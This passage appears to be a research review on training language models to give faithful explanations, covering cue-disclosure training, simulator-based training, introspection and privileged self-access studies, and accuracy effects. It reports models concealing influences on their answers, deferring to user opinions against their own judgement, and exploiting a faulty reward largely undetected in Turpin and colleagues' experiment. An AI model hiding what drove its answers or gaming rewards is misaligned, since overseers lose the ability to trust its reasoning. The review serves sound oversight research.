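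They tested the explanations by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. When an insertion changed the answer, the original explanations failed to mention it 54.8% of the time. Self-criticism reduced this to 47.6%. Lists of influential words reduced it to 37.2% when the model provided them, and to 36.0% when they were based on attention, a part of the model's internal computation. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that these models can name influential words reasonably well when asked directly, even though their explanations often omit them.

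This test counts mentions, so it favours explanations that repeat more of the input, and the revised explanations were longer. Length cannot explain all of the improvement, because self-criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement. But a model that has just received five words from a short input will naturally mention more of that input.

Prompting can also improve how an explanation looks while making it less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained each decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people would pick out, but the edits changed the models' decisions less often. Larger models did better on both counts.

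### Rewarding a mention only when it is due

Cheah and three co-authors used reinforcement learning with a reward that also penalizes unnecessary mentions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The trainer inserts a word or phrase, and the model answers again. If the answer changes, the insertion counts as influential.
3. The model writes 16 explanations for its new answer.
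4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out an uninfluential one. Otherwise it earns 0.

In one of their examples, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The question is why, and the options are "to be helpful" and "to take credit". Suppose the model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the trainer adds "secretly" before "stayed late". A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention that secrecy suggests a hidden motive. An explanation that only described how generous it is to stay late would leave out what changed the answer, and it wouldn't support the new one.

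Suppose that 4 of the 16 explanations mention "secretly", so those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. With advantages calculated as in DeepSeek's method, the four get +1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the four more likely and the others less likely. If "secretly" had not changed the answer, the rewards would have been reversed, giving the four advantages of −1.73 and the others +0.58, and training would have made the four less likely and the others more likely. If none of the 16 explanations mentioned the word, they would all receive the same reward and the model would learn nothing from that question.

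The researchers used two kinds of insertion: random adjectives or adverbs, and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favoured a wrong answer. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions were influential. A model that always or never mentions the insertion therefore earns an average reward of 0.5. Its phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion is influential and whether the model mentions it, is 0.

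The researchers first used supervised training to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word or opinion had changed their answer. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between these predictions and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. But when the trained models had to explain their answers in their own words, they generally did not mention the insertions whose influence they could now detect. Some wrote that the inserted word did not affect their decision.

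Reinforcement learning did teach disclosure. The table shows the phi-CCT before and after training, first on held-out questions from the two datasets used in training, then on two datasets that the models had not trained on:

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
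| User opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| User opinions | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

On new datasets, the correlation for random words stayed close to zero. Only the models trained on opinions clearly improved, and the highest correlation, 0.69, comes from a single model.

The results may be stronger for opinions because the model could score well by following the rule "mention the opinion if my answer matches it". The opinion always favours a wrong answer, so if a model that usually answers correctly agrees with it, the opinion has probably influenced the model. No such rule works for random words, where the model has to distinguish a word like "secretly" from one that made no difference.

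Training on one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The one visible exception was Llama, whose score for random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions. The paper's text describes this transfer as going from random words to opinions, but its table shows no meaningful gain in that direction. Qwen did not improve in either direction.

The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they did not mention the insertion. A short explanation is a safe way to get the reward because it is less likely to contain an uninfluential word by accident. However, it can leave out context that a reader needs. The models did not start copying more of the input to include the right word. The study did not measure whether people found the new explanations plausible or whether task accuracy changed. It also fixed the influence labels before training, so they could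 become outdated as the model changed.

The automatic check for mentions can reward explanations that don't acknowledge an inserted word's influence and miss ones that do. In one question, inserting "tutorially" into an option changed Llama's answer. Its explanation after training included the phrase "organized in a tutorially fashion" and earned the reward, although it didn't indicate that the word had made a difference. In another question, the inserted word was "smilingly". Before training, Qwen explained that the second sentence introduced the idea of smiling, which the first did not mention. This was a reasonable account of why its answer had changed, but it earned no reward because it did not contain the exact word.

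### Training with a simulator

A simulator avoids this problem because it responds to what the explanation implies, not to whether a particular word appears. Peter Hase, who worked on the early game between an explainer and a simulator, returned to the idea with Christopher Potts in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They applied it to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each round of training has five steps:

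1. The trainer creates pairs of questions. In the main experiments, one version contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the other does not.
2. The model reasons about and answers both versions.
3. A simulator reads the version with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
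4. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state how the cue affected the answer. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. The model trains on the faithful reasoning as good examples and the unfaithful reasoning as bad ones.

Apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for a pair of good and bad examples is

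loss = −R × log p(good example) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad example))

The loss falls as the good example becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, but the bad one counts for less. R is a weight that rises to 5 when the reasoning changes whether the simulator's prediction is right. To find these cases, the trainer also has the simulator predict from the model's answer alone.

One question came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A woman asked whether it was really such a big deal that she had eaten the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. The prompt added that the user thought the answer was "no". Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered "no" and reasoned that eating the donut was minor. After training, it reasoned that eating it was clearly inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes". It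 continued, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". A simulator can now predict that the model would answer "yes" if the user had not given an opinion.

On natural language inference, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms, where the simulator wrongly concluded that a cue had changed the answer, stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two rates in a score called the G-mean:

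G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × (1 − false alarm rate))

For example, detecting 80% of influences with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a G-mean of √(0.80 × 0.95) = 0.87. Reasoning that always or never indicates an influence scores 0. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator did not improve when it saw only the answers, so the gain came from the reasoning.

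Training raised the G-mean of Qwen3-235B by 36 points, while the most effective prompt, which described the test to the model in detail, raised it by only about 11. The effects of training also carried over to new material. After training on general-knowledge questions with cues, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions.

### Why rewriting helps

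Hase and Potts compared their method with reinforcement learning that used the same simulator-based score but no rewriting. Reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, while their method took two. On kinds of cue the model had not seen in training, their method reached 81%, while reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67%.

Rewriting's advantage makes sense if the model rarely discloses cues by itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen disclosures that the model happens to produce, whereas rewriting supplies an example for almost every case. Reinforcement learning also increased the average length of the reasoning from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it almost unchanged at 133. In Cheah's experiments, reinforcement learning instead shortened the explanations, perhaps partly because the reward penalized any mention of an uninfluential word,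 so a longer explanation carried more risk.

These results also narrow the conclusion that supervised training teaches models to detect influences but not to disclose them. Cheah's supervised examples contained only "yes" or "no", so the models had no examples of explanations that disclosed an influence. Hase and Potts gave their model full examples of reasoning that disclosed an influence, and it learned to write similar reasoning.

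### Where the gains run out

Most of the evidence for this method comes from *persuading* cues, which push the model towards an answer. Hase and Potts also tried *dissuading* cues, such as a fake comment in the input that marks one option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% after training and testing with persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% with dissuading cues. In the dissuading case, the model fitted the training examples perfectly but did not apply what it had learned to new questions. The researchers note that language models have long had trouble with negation, which these cues rely on.

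The simulator's accuracy also improved only slightly, by about 2 points, on related questions without a cue. A language model wrote these by changing each original question, for instance to ask for the least likely option instead of the most likely one. On two of the four datasets, at least some of the gain came from more informative reasoning. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict, but its reasoning did not become more informative. On a fifth dataset, which mainly tests factual knowledge, accuracy fell slightly.

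One reason may be that the model can't know what it will need to explain. Hase and Potts tested this by moving the cue from the question the model explains to the question the simulator has to predict, so the model had to guess which cue would appear. For example, its reasoning might describe how it would treat a comment in an answer key, while the simulator's question contained a professor's opinion. Any short explanation of behaviour on related questions faces the same difficulty, because someone could change any of many features.

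*Would this change your answer?* gives further reason for caution about everyday use. Before training, explanations from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 397-billion-parameter model did not help any of five simulators, and training brought no consistent improvement. Mayne and colleagues found positive results, but perhaps because they used a different kind of task. Training on cues can therefore make a model disclose them much more often without making its explanations a reliable guide to the rest of its behaviour.

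### Disclosing a cue and still following it

In the donut example, the model still gives the answer the user wanted, and the only change is that it now discloses why. This is by design, since Hase and Potts reward accurate reasoning about a cue whether or not the cue is a good reason for the answer. They chose the weight of 5 partly because it kept the larger models following cues about as often as before. A higher weight could train a model to follow cues more often, because the heavily weighted examples are mostly ones in which it did so.

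*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's explanations and behaviour agree. An explanation can be faithful even if the behaviour it describes is bad. In the paper's extreme example, a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it would show an overseer where the model refuses too much or too little.

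Disclosure is most valuable when later training might reward a model for following cues. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first used verbalization fine-tuning. They found questions on which a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet then took the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent and edited it as little as possible so that it reached the cued answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then trained Llama on these edited examples, which covered two kinds of cue.

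Next came reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. For 90% of the questions, the model earned the reward only by choosing the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. The researchers compared three starting points: the original model, a model trained to ignore cues, and the model trained to disclose them. The results are for five kinds of cue that did not appear in the first stage of training:

| First stage of training | Disclosed the cue, before faulty reward | Disclosed the cue, after faulty reward | Undetected cue-following, after faulty reward |
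|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To disclose cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column shows the share of all answers that follow the cue without disclosing it. After training with the faulty reward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so this share could be low only if the models usually disclosed them.

The disclosure rate rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Turpin and colleagues think that a model that already sometimes discloses cues learns more easily to follow them openly, and that reinforcement learning then strengthens disclosure along with cue-following. Without a faulty reward, training the model to ignore cues worked better. It left 2.5% of answers following a cue undetected, compared with 6% after training for disclosure and 9% with no training.

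A model trained to disclose influences might start claiming influences that don't exist. This was rare before training with the faulty reward, when the model correctly claimed no influence in 97% of cases where a new kind of cue had not affected its answer. By the end of that training, it disclosed a cue almost every time, which was accurate only because it was following nearly all of them. The disclosures also became less informative. Early ones often gave both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have chosen, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a cue. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, where a model has to reason its way to an exploit, practice at discussing exploits could help it find new ones.

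Hase and Potts compared their method with verbalization fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions, using gpt-oss-120b. Their method raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, the stage at which Turpin and colleagues saw the largest rise in disclosure.

A system can also stop an undisclosed cue from affecting the answer. The system in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) checks whether the explanation credits the cue, and can remove the cue before the model gives its final answer. The paper proves that the explanation then credits any cue that still influences the answer, provided that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and the check is never wrong. This method does not train the model, and the system has to know which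 part of the input is the cue.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

The methods described so far train a model to report what influenced its answer. Another approach tries to make the written reasoning itself influence the answer more. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) does this with a framework called FRODO, which uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other uses the question and that reasoning to produce the answer.

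The researchers used no human-written rationales for the training questions. They took silver rationales from GPT-3 and had a language model write *counterfactual* rationales, which lead to a different answer. The model that writes the reasoning learned through direct preference optimization to prefer the correct version to counterfactual or irrelevant ones. The model that answers had three training goals:

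- Given the correct reasoning, it should give the correct answer.
- Given the counterfactual reasoning, it should give the answer to which that reasoning leads.
- The correct answer should score clearly higher with the correct reasoning than with the counterfactual reasoning.

The counterfactual reasoning objective discourages the model from answering from the question alone. The same question appears in training with two different answers, and the model can tell which one to give only from the reasoning.

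Paul and colleagues tested how much models relied on their reasoning by replacing it with reasoning written for a different question and recording how far accuracy fell. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The replacement reasoning was about Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon, so a model that relied on it would change its answer from "no" to "yes". On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 39.9 points for FRODO and 32.2 points for a model with ordinary fine-tuning on silver rationales. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, it fell by 31.2 points for FRODO and 29.2 for the other model.

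A larger drop shows that the reasoning has more influence on the answer, but a user would not always want that. A careful reader would notice that the reasoning about Neptune doesn't answer a question about Vulcan. When the researchers gave GPT-4 altered steps for mathematics problems, it identified them as wrong and continued with correct ones. A model that depends more on its written steps may also still leave out a cue that led to them.

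Some evidence suggests that training a model's reasoning to affect its answers can also make the reasoning more likely to disclose what influenced them. *CRoS* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that has a causal effect on the answer, calculated using scrambled versions of the reasoning. It then tests how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer. The original model's reasoning did so 20.2% of the time on average, with rates from 7% to 50% for different kinds of hint. The average was 18.8% after training on correct answers alone and 34.0% with the added reward, although the training didn't specifically ask for the reasoning to mention hints. Even with the added reward, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint about two-thirds of the time.

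## Does a trained model report on itself or imitate its training data?

Training a model to explain its answers can also change the answers. This is a problem for any method that prepares its example explanations in advance, because they describe the model before training. If the answers change, even a model that learned from these examples perfectly would explain the old model's answers instead of its own.

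Cheah's reinforcement learning method has this weakness because it tests which insertions are influential only once, before training begins. Repeating the tests throughout training would address this, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examined whether repeated testing is necessary by comparing a trained model's explanations with its current behaviour and with the earlier behaviour that its training examples described.

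### Which version does the model describe?

Guo and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, and most of their analysis uses general-knowledge questions with a cue such as "Hint: A". Their method has four steps:

1. The original model answers each question with the cue and again without it.
2. A program turns the two answers into a label, a sentence in a fixed form stating whether removing the cue would change the answer, and to what.
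3. The trainer fine-tunes the model to produce these labels when asked about the cue, without writing out any reasoning first. A second part of the loss holds the model's ordinary answers near the original ones.
4. The trained model answers held-out questions with and without the cue. This gives a new set of labels that describe its current behaviour.

The loss is

loss = −log p(label | question about the cue) + λ × KL(original model's answers ‖ trained model's answers)

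The second term resembles the penalty for drift in reinforcement learning, but it applies only to the model's answers, so its explanations can change freely. The answers still drifted a little with λ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, and this drift makes the test possible.

Suppose the original model picks A when the hint points to A, and B when there is no hint. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. During training, the model stops following the hint on such questions and picks B either way. If it has learned only to describe the original model, it will report that its answer would change, whereas if it describes itself, it will report that its answer would stay the same.

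Only questions on which the old and new labels disagree can distinguish the two possibilities. If the labels agree on 80% of questions, a model that perfectly imitates the original would match the old labels every time and the new ones 80% of the time. For a model that perfectly describes itself, these figures would be reversed.

### What happened when the labels disagreed

Guo and colleagues tested the model on two other tasks. In one, the model judged forum posts like the one about the last donut, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. In the other, the model decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue described the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher. Before training, the model correctly explained the cue's effect only 14–18% of the time on the three tasks, even with examples in its prompt.

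When the old and new labels disagreed, the trained model described its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for forum posts and 63% for refusals. Refusals are harder because the model has to anticipate a property of a whole response instead of a single letter or verdict. The training data also had very few cases in which removing the cue led to a refusal, and the model never learned to predict these refusals.

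The effect depended on the behaviour term in the loss. Without it, the model's explanations fitted the original model better than the current one, and its answers drifted much further from the original's. By the end of training on hints, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original's for about 54% of questions, compared with 86% when the term was included.

Another possible explanation is that the new behaviour was easier to explain. For example, if the trained model had stopped following hints altogether, "would not change" would always be correct. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the trained model's answers and labels. The copy matched those labels 78.5% of the time, which is also how often the trained model had matched the original's labels. The trained model matched its own labels about 88% of the time, so it had an advantage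 that the copy could not get from the same data.

The researchers then looked for a cause inside the network. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer and token, from one run into the other. For each position, they measured how much this changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the behaviour term and 0.20 for the untrained model.

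All three models would probably show some correlation anyway, because the question about the cue contains the original question. But the higher figure suggests that training led the model to explain its answers using some of the computation that produces them. The explanation also has to predict the answer the model would give without the hint, and the evidence for this part is weaker. The answer and the explanation changed together only when the researchers copied activations in one direction, and they could not say why.

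### How far can the labels go out of date?

Guo and colleagues suspected that a model learns to describe itself if its training labels match its current behaviour often enough. To test this, they replaced the labels at every step so that a set share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were randomly wrong. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than the original model's. When 60% or fewer were correct, they fitted neither. The model's answers drifted from the original's by about the same amount in every case, so differences in drift could not explain the result.

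The 70% threshold did not hold in another experiment, where the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on labels from Llama 3.1 8B that agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of questions. The trained model still described itself better than it described either original model, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%. The random-label experiment used a learning rate five times as high, so each update changed the model more. At the usual rate, even many wrong labels did little damage.

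Other results count against the hypothesis more directly. Higher learning rates made the model's behaviour drift further from the labels, which should have weakened self-description. Instead, self-description's advantage over describing the original model grew, although both became less accurate. Guo and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. The smaller LoRA versions showed no advantage for self-description, even though the model's behaviour had drifted. Agreement with the labels therefore seems to be one factor among several, and the researchers describe their account as incomplete.

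The explanations also reflected behaviour the model learned from other training. In one test, the researchers added science questions full of invented words, such as "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained the model only to answer them. It then explained the effect of hints with 90.5% accuracy on these questions and 79.8% on new ones of the same kind. In other tests, they added warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more eager to agree with users, or blunt refusals of harmful requests. In each case, the model's explanations changed along with its behaviour.

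This makes outdated labels less worrying for reinforcement learning but doesn't rule out a problem. Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with a fixed sentence form, where a wrong label is one bad example among many. In Cheah's method, a label determines which explanations earn the reward. If "secretly" no longer changes the model's answer about Jordan, an outdated label will still reward explanations that mention it. A penalty that holds the model's answers steady might keep such cases rare, but the experiments did not test whether explanations keep matching the model's behaviour when the reward favours ones that don't. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue, so a model that can explain the effect of hints may not be able to explain other influences.

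### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

Privileged access is the philosophical term for the special relationship people have with their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise in themselves without watching their own behaviour, while anyone else has to look for signs. Researchers usually say a language model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact better than another model with the same evidence. If the other model does just as well, the reports may come from general knowledge of how such models behave.

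Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict a property of their own answers without giving the answers first. For example, a model might have to name the second character of the next word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", which is "u" if it would write "Fuji". The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. Training GPT-4o on more examples of Llama's behaviour raised its accuracy only to 35.2%. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so a difference in general ability between the models doesn't alone explain the results.

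The researchers then changed how GPT-4o behaved by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues later found the same pattern with hints and refusals.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would answer and then identifying the property they were asked about. This would explain why the method failed when the output was long, as when a model had to predict the name of the main character in a story it would write. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them, which was the task closest to explanation. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while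 GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

### Explaining what happens inside

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find a clear advantage when they trained models to predict the effect of a hint. For other tasks, they used labels from methods that examine a model's internals rather than its behaviour. One task was to describe which inputs activate a feature, which is a direction in the network's activations. For example, "city names" is a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". In another task, the researchers replaced some of the activations while the model was completing a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the explaining model had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what.

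For each task, they trained a copy of the model under study and also a different model, using the same kind of labels:

| Task | Model under study | Score of its copy | Score of a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Predict the effect of replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

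For features, the score is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely the description matches a reference. The other two rows show the percentage of predictions that were fully correct. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 5.0% on replaced activations and 8.9% on hints, so it had to learn to give these reports.

The copy also needed fewer examples, which matters in practice because reference descriptions take a lot of resources to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures of feature description. Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

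Li and colleagues kept the model under study fixed and trained only a copy of it. The copy learned to describe the original, but its own computation may have changed during training. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. Guo and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether the trained model describes itself.

The advantage may also come more from similarity than from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as the copy did, with a score of 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 when it had to learn from scratch to convert the smaller model's activations into a usable form. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained this conversion to align the two models' activations. A model can apparently describe another's features fairly well if the two encode information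 in similar ways. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a related objection to comparisons like Binder's. Without any introspection, a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two differ in their training data or learned tendencies.

### Swapping the explanation

The experiments so far used special questions with short answers. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary explanations by swapping them between models. They replaced a model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Simulators from outside both families then used it to predict the first model's answer to a related case. The table shows the normalized simulatability gain, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations provided:

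| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the explaining model had access to. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

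The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from another model kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the information that helped the simulators was available to another model that saw only the case and the answer. For example, any capable model can guess that age mattered in a judgement about heart disease.

### Preferences that no one could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, removed the option of guessing by giving models arbitrary preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. Each decision-maker chose the option with the higher total of

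Σ weight × value of the attribute

If Macbeth had a weight of +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor space, he would tend to prefer small condos with high ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker without showing them the weights. They then asked the models in a separate conversation how heavily they would weigh each attribute.

The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used in their choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The models could not have worked out the weights from their own choices, because those choices weren't in the conversation. Common sense doesn't explain the result either, since the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 when the original models answered the same questions.

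The researchers next trained the models to report the assigned weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had learned the assigned weights only approximately, so here too training on imperfect labels improved reports about actual behaviour. Reports also improved for 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the models had to imagine, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since general knowledge of what people like could help with both the choices and the reports.

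Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also store a description of Macbeth's tastes, which the model can repeat without examining how it chooses. The report would still be accurate, but it could become outdated if later training changed the choices without changing the stored description.

### When self-reports follow the text

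A model can also appear to report on itself by reading its own output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a sentence and then judge from it whether the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. They counted a correct judgement as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the report.

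Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare this to someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that another person has used on them, and reports a fever. They repeated the experiment with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, asking for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always judged their sampling temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models shown the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature as accurately as the model that wrote it, but none did better than chance.

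Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that prompts itself and then judges its temperature from the resulting text does not qualify, because an outsider could do the same with no more computation. A model that could read the temperature from its own internal configuration would qualify if an outsider needed much more computation to find it.

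Their negative result is compatible with the positive ones, because the models had no training in this kind of report, and temperature is unusually hard for a model to report. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the words that are chosen. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to facts about their own behaviour, even without special training, but that this ability does not transfer easily between tasks.

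### Accurate reports without full access

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough to show introspection in a strong sense. They also require a model to represent its internal states as internal states, not just use them. A simple program could output "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable, and an outsider who saw only the input could not match them, but the program would not represent its own state. In their view, a model that simulates its own answer, as Binder and colleagues suggest, could have privileged access and still fail this condition.

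Singh and colleagues also found that some earlier evidence does not show privileged access. In one line of work, models learned from examples to predict labels based on their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input text alone, and these did as well as the models or better. In another, Claude models sometimes detected when researchers had added a concept to their activations. When Singh and colleagues tried this with four open models, the models often gave the same report after an ordinary prompt that pushed them towards the concept, so they may only have detected that something was unusual. The models in these tests had no training in self-report, so the results don't rule out that training could teach it.

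*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The evidence is strongest for reports about behaviour. After suitable training, a model can report how a change to its input would affect its answer, and these reports can stay accurate as the model changes. Guo and colleagues state that they do not claim complete access to the model's internal computation.

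Training on the effects of changed inputs would therefore not correct an account like Claude's description of carrying the 1, because the labels don't depend on how the model reached its answer. Li and colleagues' labels for replaced activations do depend on the inner process, but even the trained copy fully predicted the effects of these replacements in only 64% of cases. Li and colleagues recommend checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

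## Does learning to explain raise or lower task accuracy?

Training a model to explain its answers also changes the answers, and most users will want to know whether they become more or less accurate. Published results point both ways, even for the same dataset. On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-J did 12.5 points better with STaR than after training on answers alone. Feng and colleagues tried both kinds of training with Llama 2 7B and found that STaR did 13 points worse. On MultiArith, the set of arithmetic word problems, the same Llama model did 61 points better with STaR. The table adds Self-motivated Learning, their own method, which follows fine-tuning on rationales with reinforcement learning:

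| Training | GPT-J, CommonsenseQA | Llama 2 7B, CommonsenseQA | Llama 2 7B, MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0% | 76.6% | 11.7% |
| STaR | 72.5% | 63.6% | 72.8% |
| Self-motivated Learning | not tested | 78.0% | 80.0% |

### Why the CommonsenseQA results disagree

Llama 2 is a stronger model than GPT-J. With worked examples in the prompt and no training, it answered 50.6% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 36.6% for GPT-J. When both models were trained on answers alone, Llama 2 scored 16.6 points higher, which accounts for about two-thirds of the 25-point swing between the two studies. The rest must have another cause, because STaR scored 8.9 points lower with Llama 2 than with GPT-J, and a stronger base model should have helped.

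Details of the training could explain some of this. Zelikman and colleagues kept the example rationales in the prompt during fine-tuning, which raised GPT-J's accuracy from 69.9% to 72.5%, and from 60.9% to 68.8% in a version of STaR without hints. With neither the examples nor the hints, STaR was less than one point better than training on answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues also ran the training loop until accuracy stopped improving and reported the best result. Feng and colleagues ran their own version of STaR, and small differences in procedure could easily have lowered its accuracy by several points.

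Accuracy also depends on what the training rewards. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own filtered rationales, it scored 69.5% on CommonsenseQA, seven points below the model trained on answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then raised its score to 77.6%. The model still wrote a rationale before each answer, so having to write one had not caused the lower accuracy. A more likely cause is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce every word of a rationale, whether or not it helps with the answer. With the full method, reinforcement learning corrected 162 of the 1,221 test answers and made 59 correct ones wrong.

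This result doesn't show that rationales improve accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The full method got 17 more questions right than training on answers alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because the model trained on answers had no reinforcement learning, which might have improved it as well.

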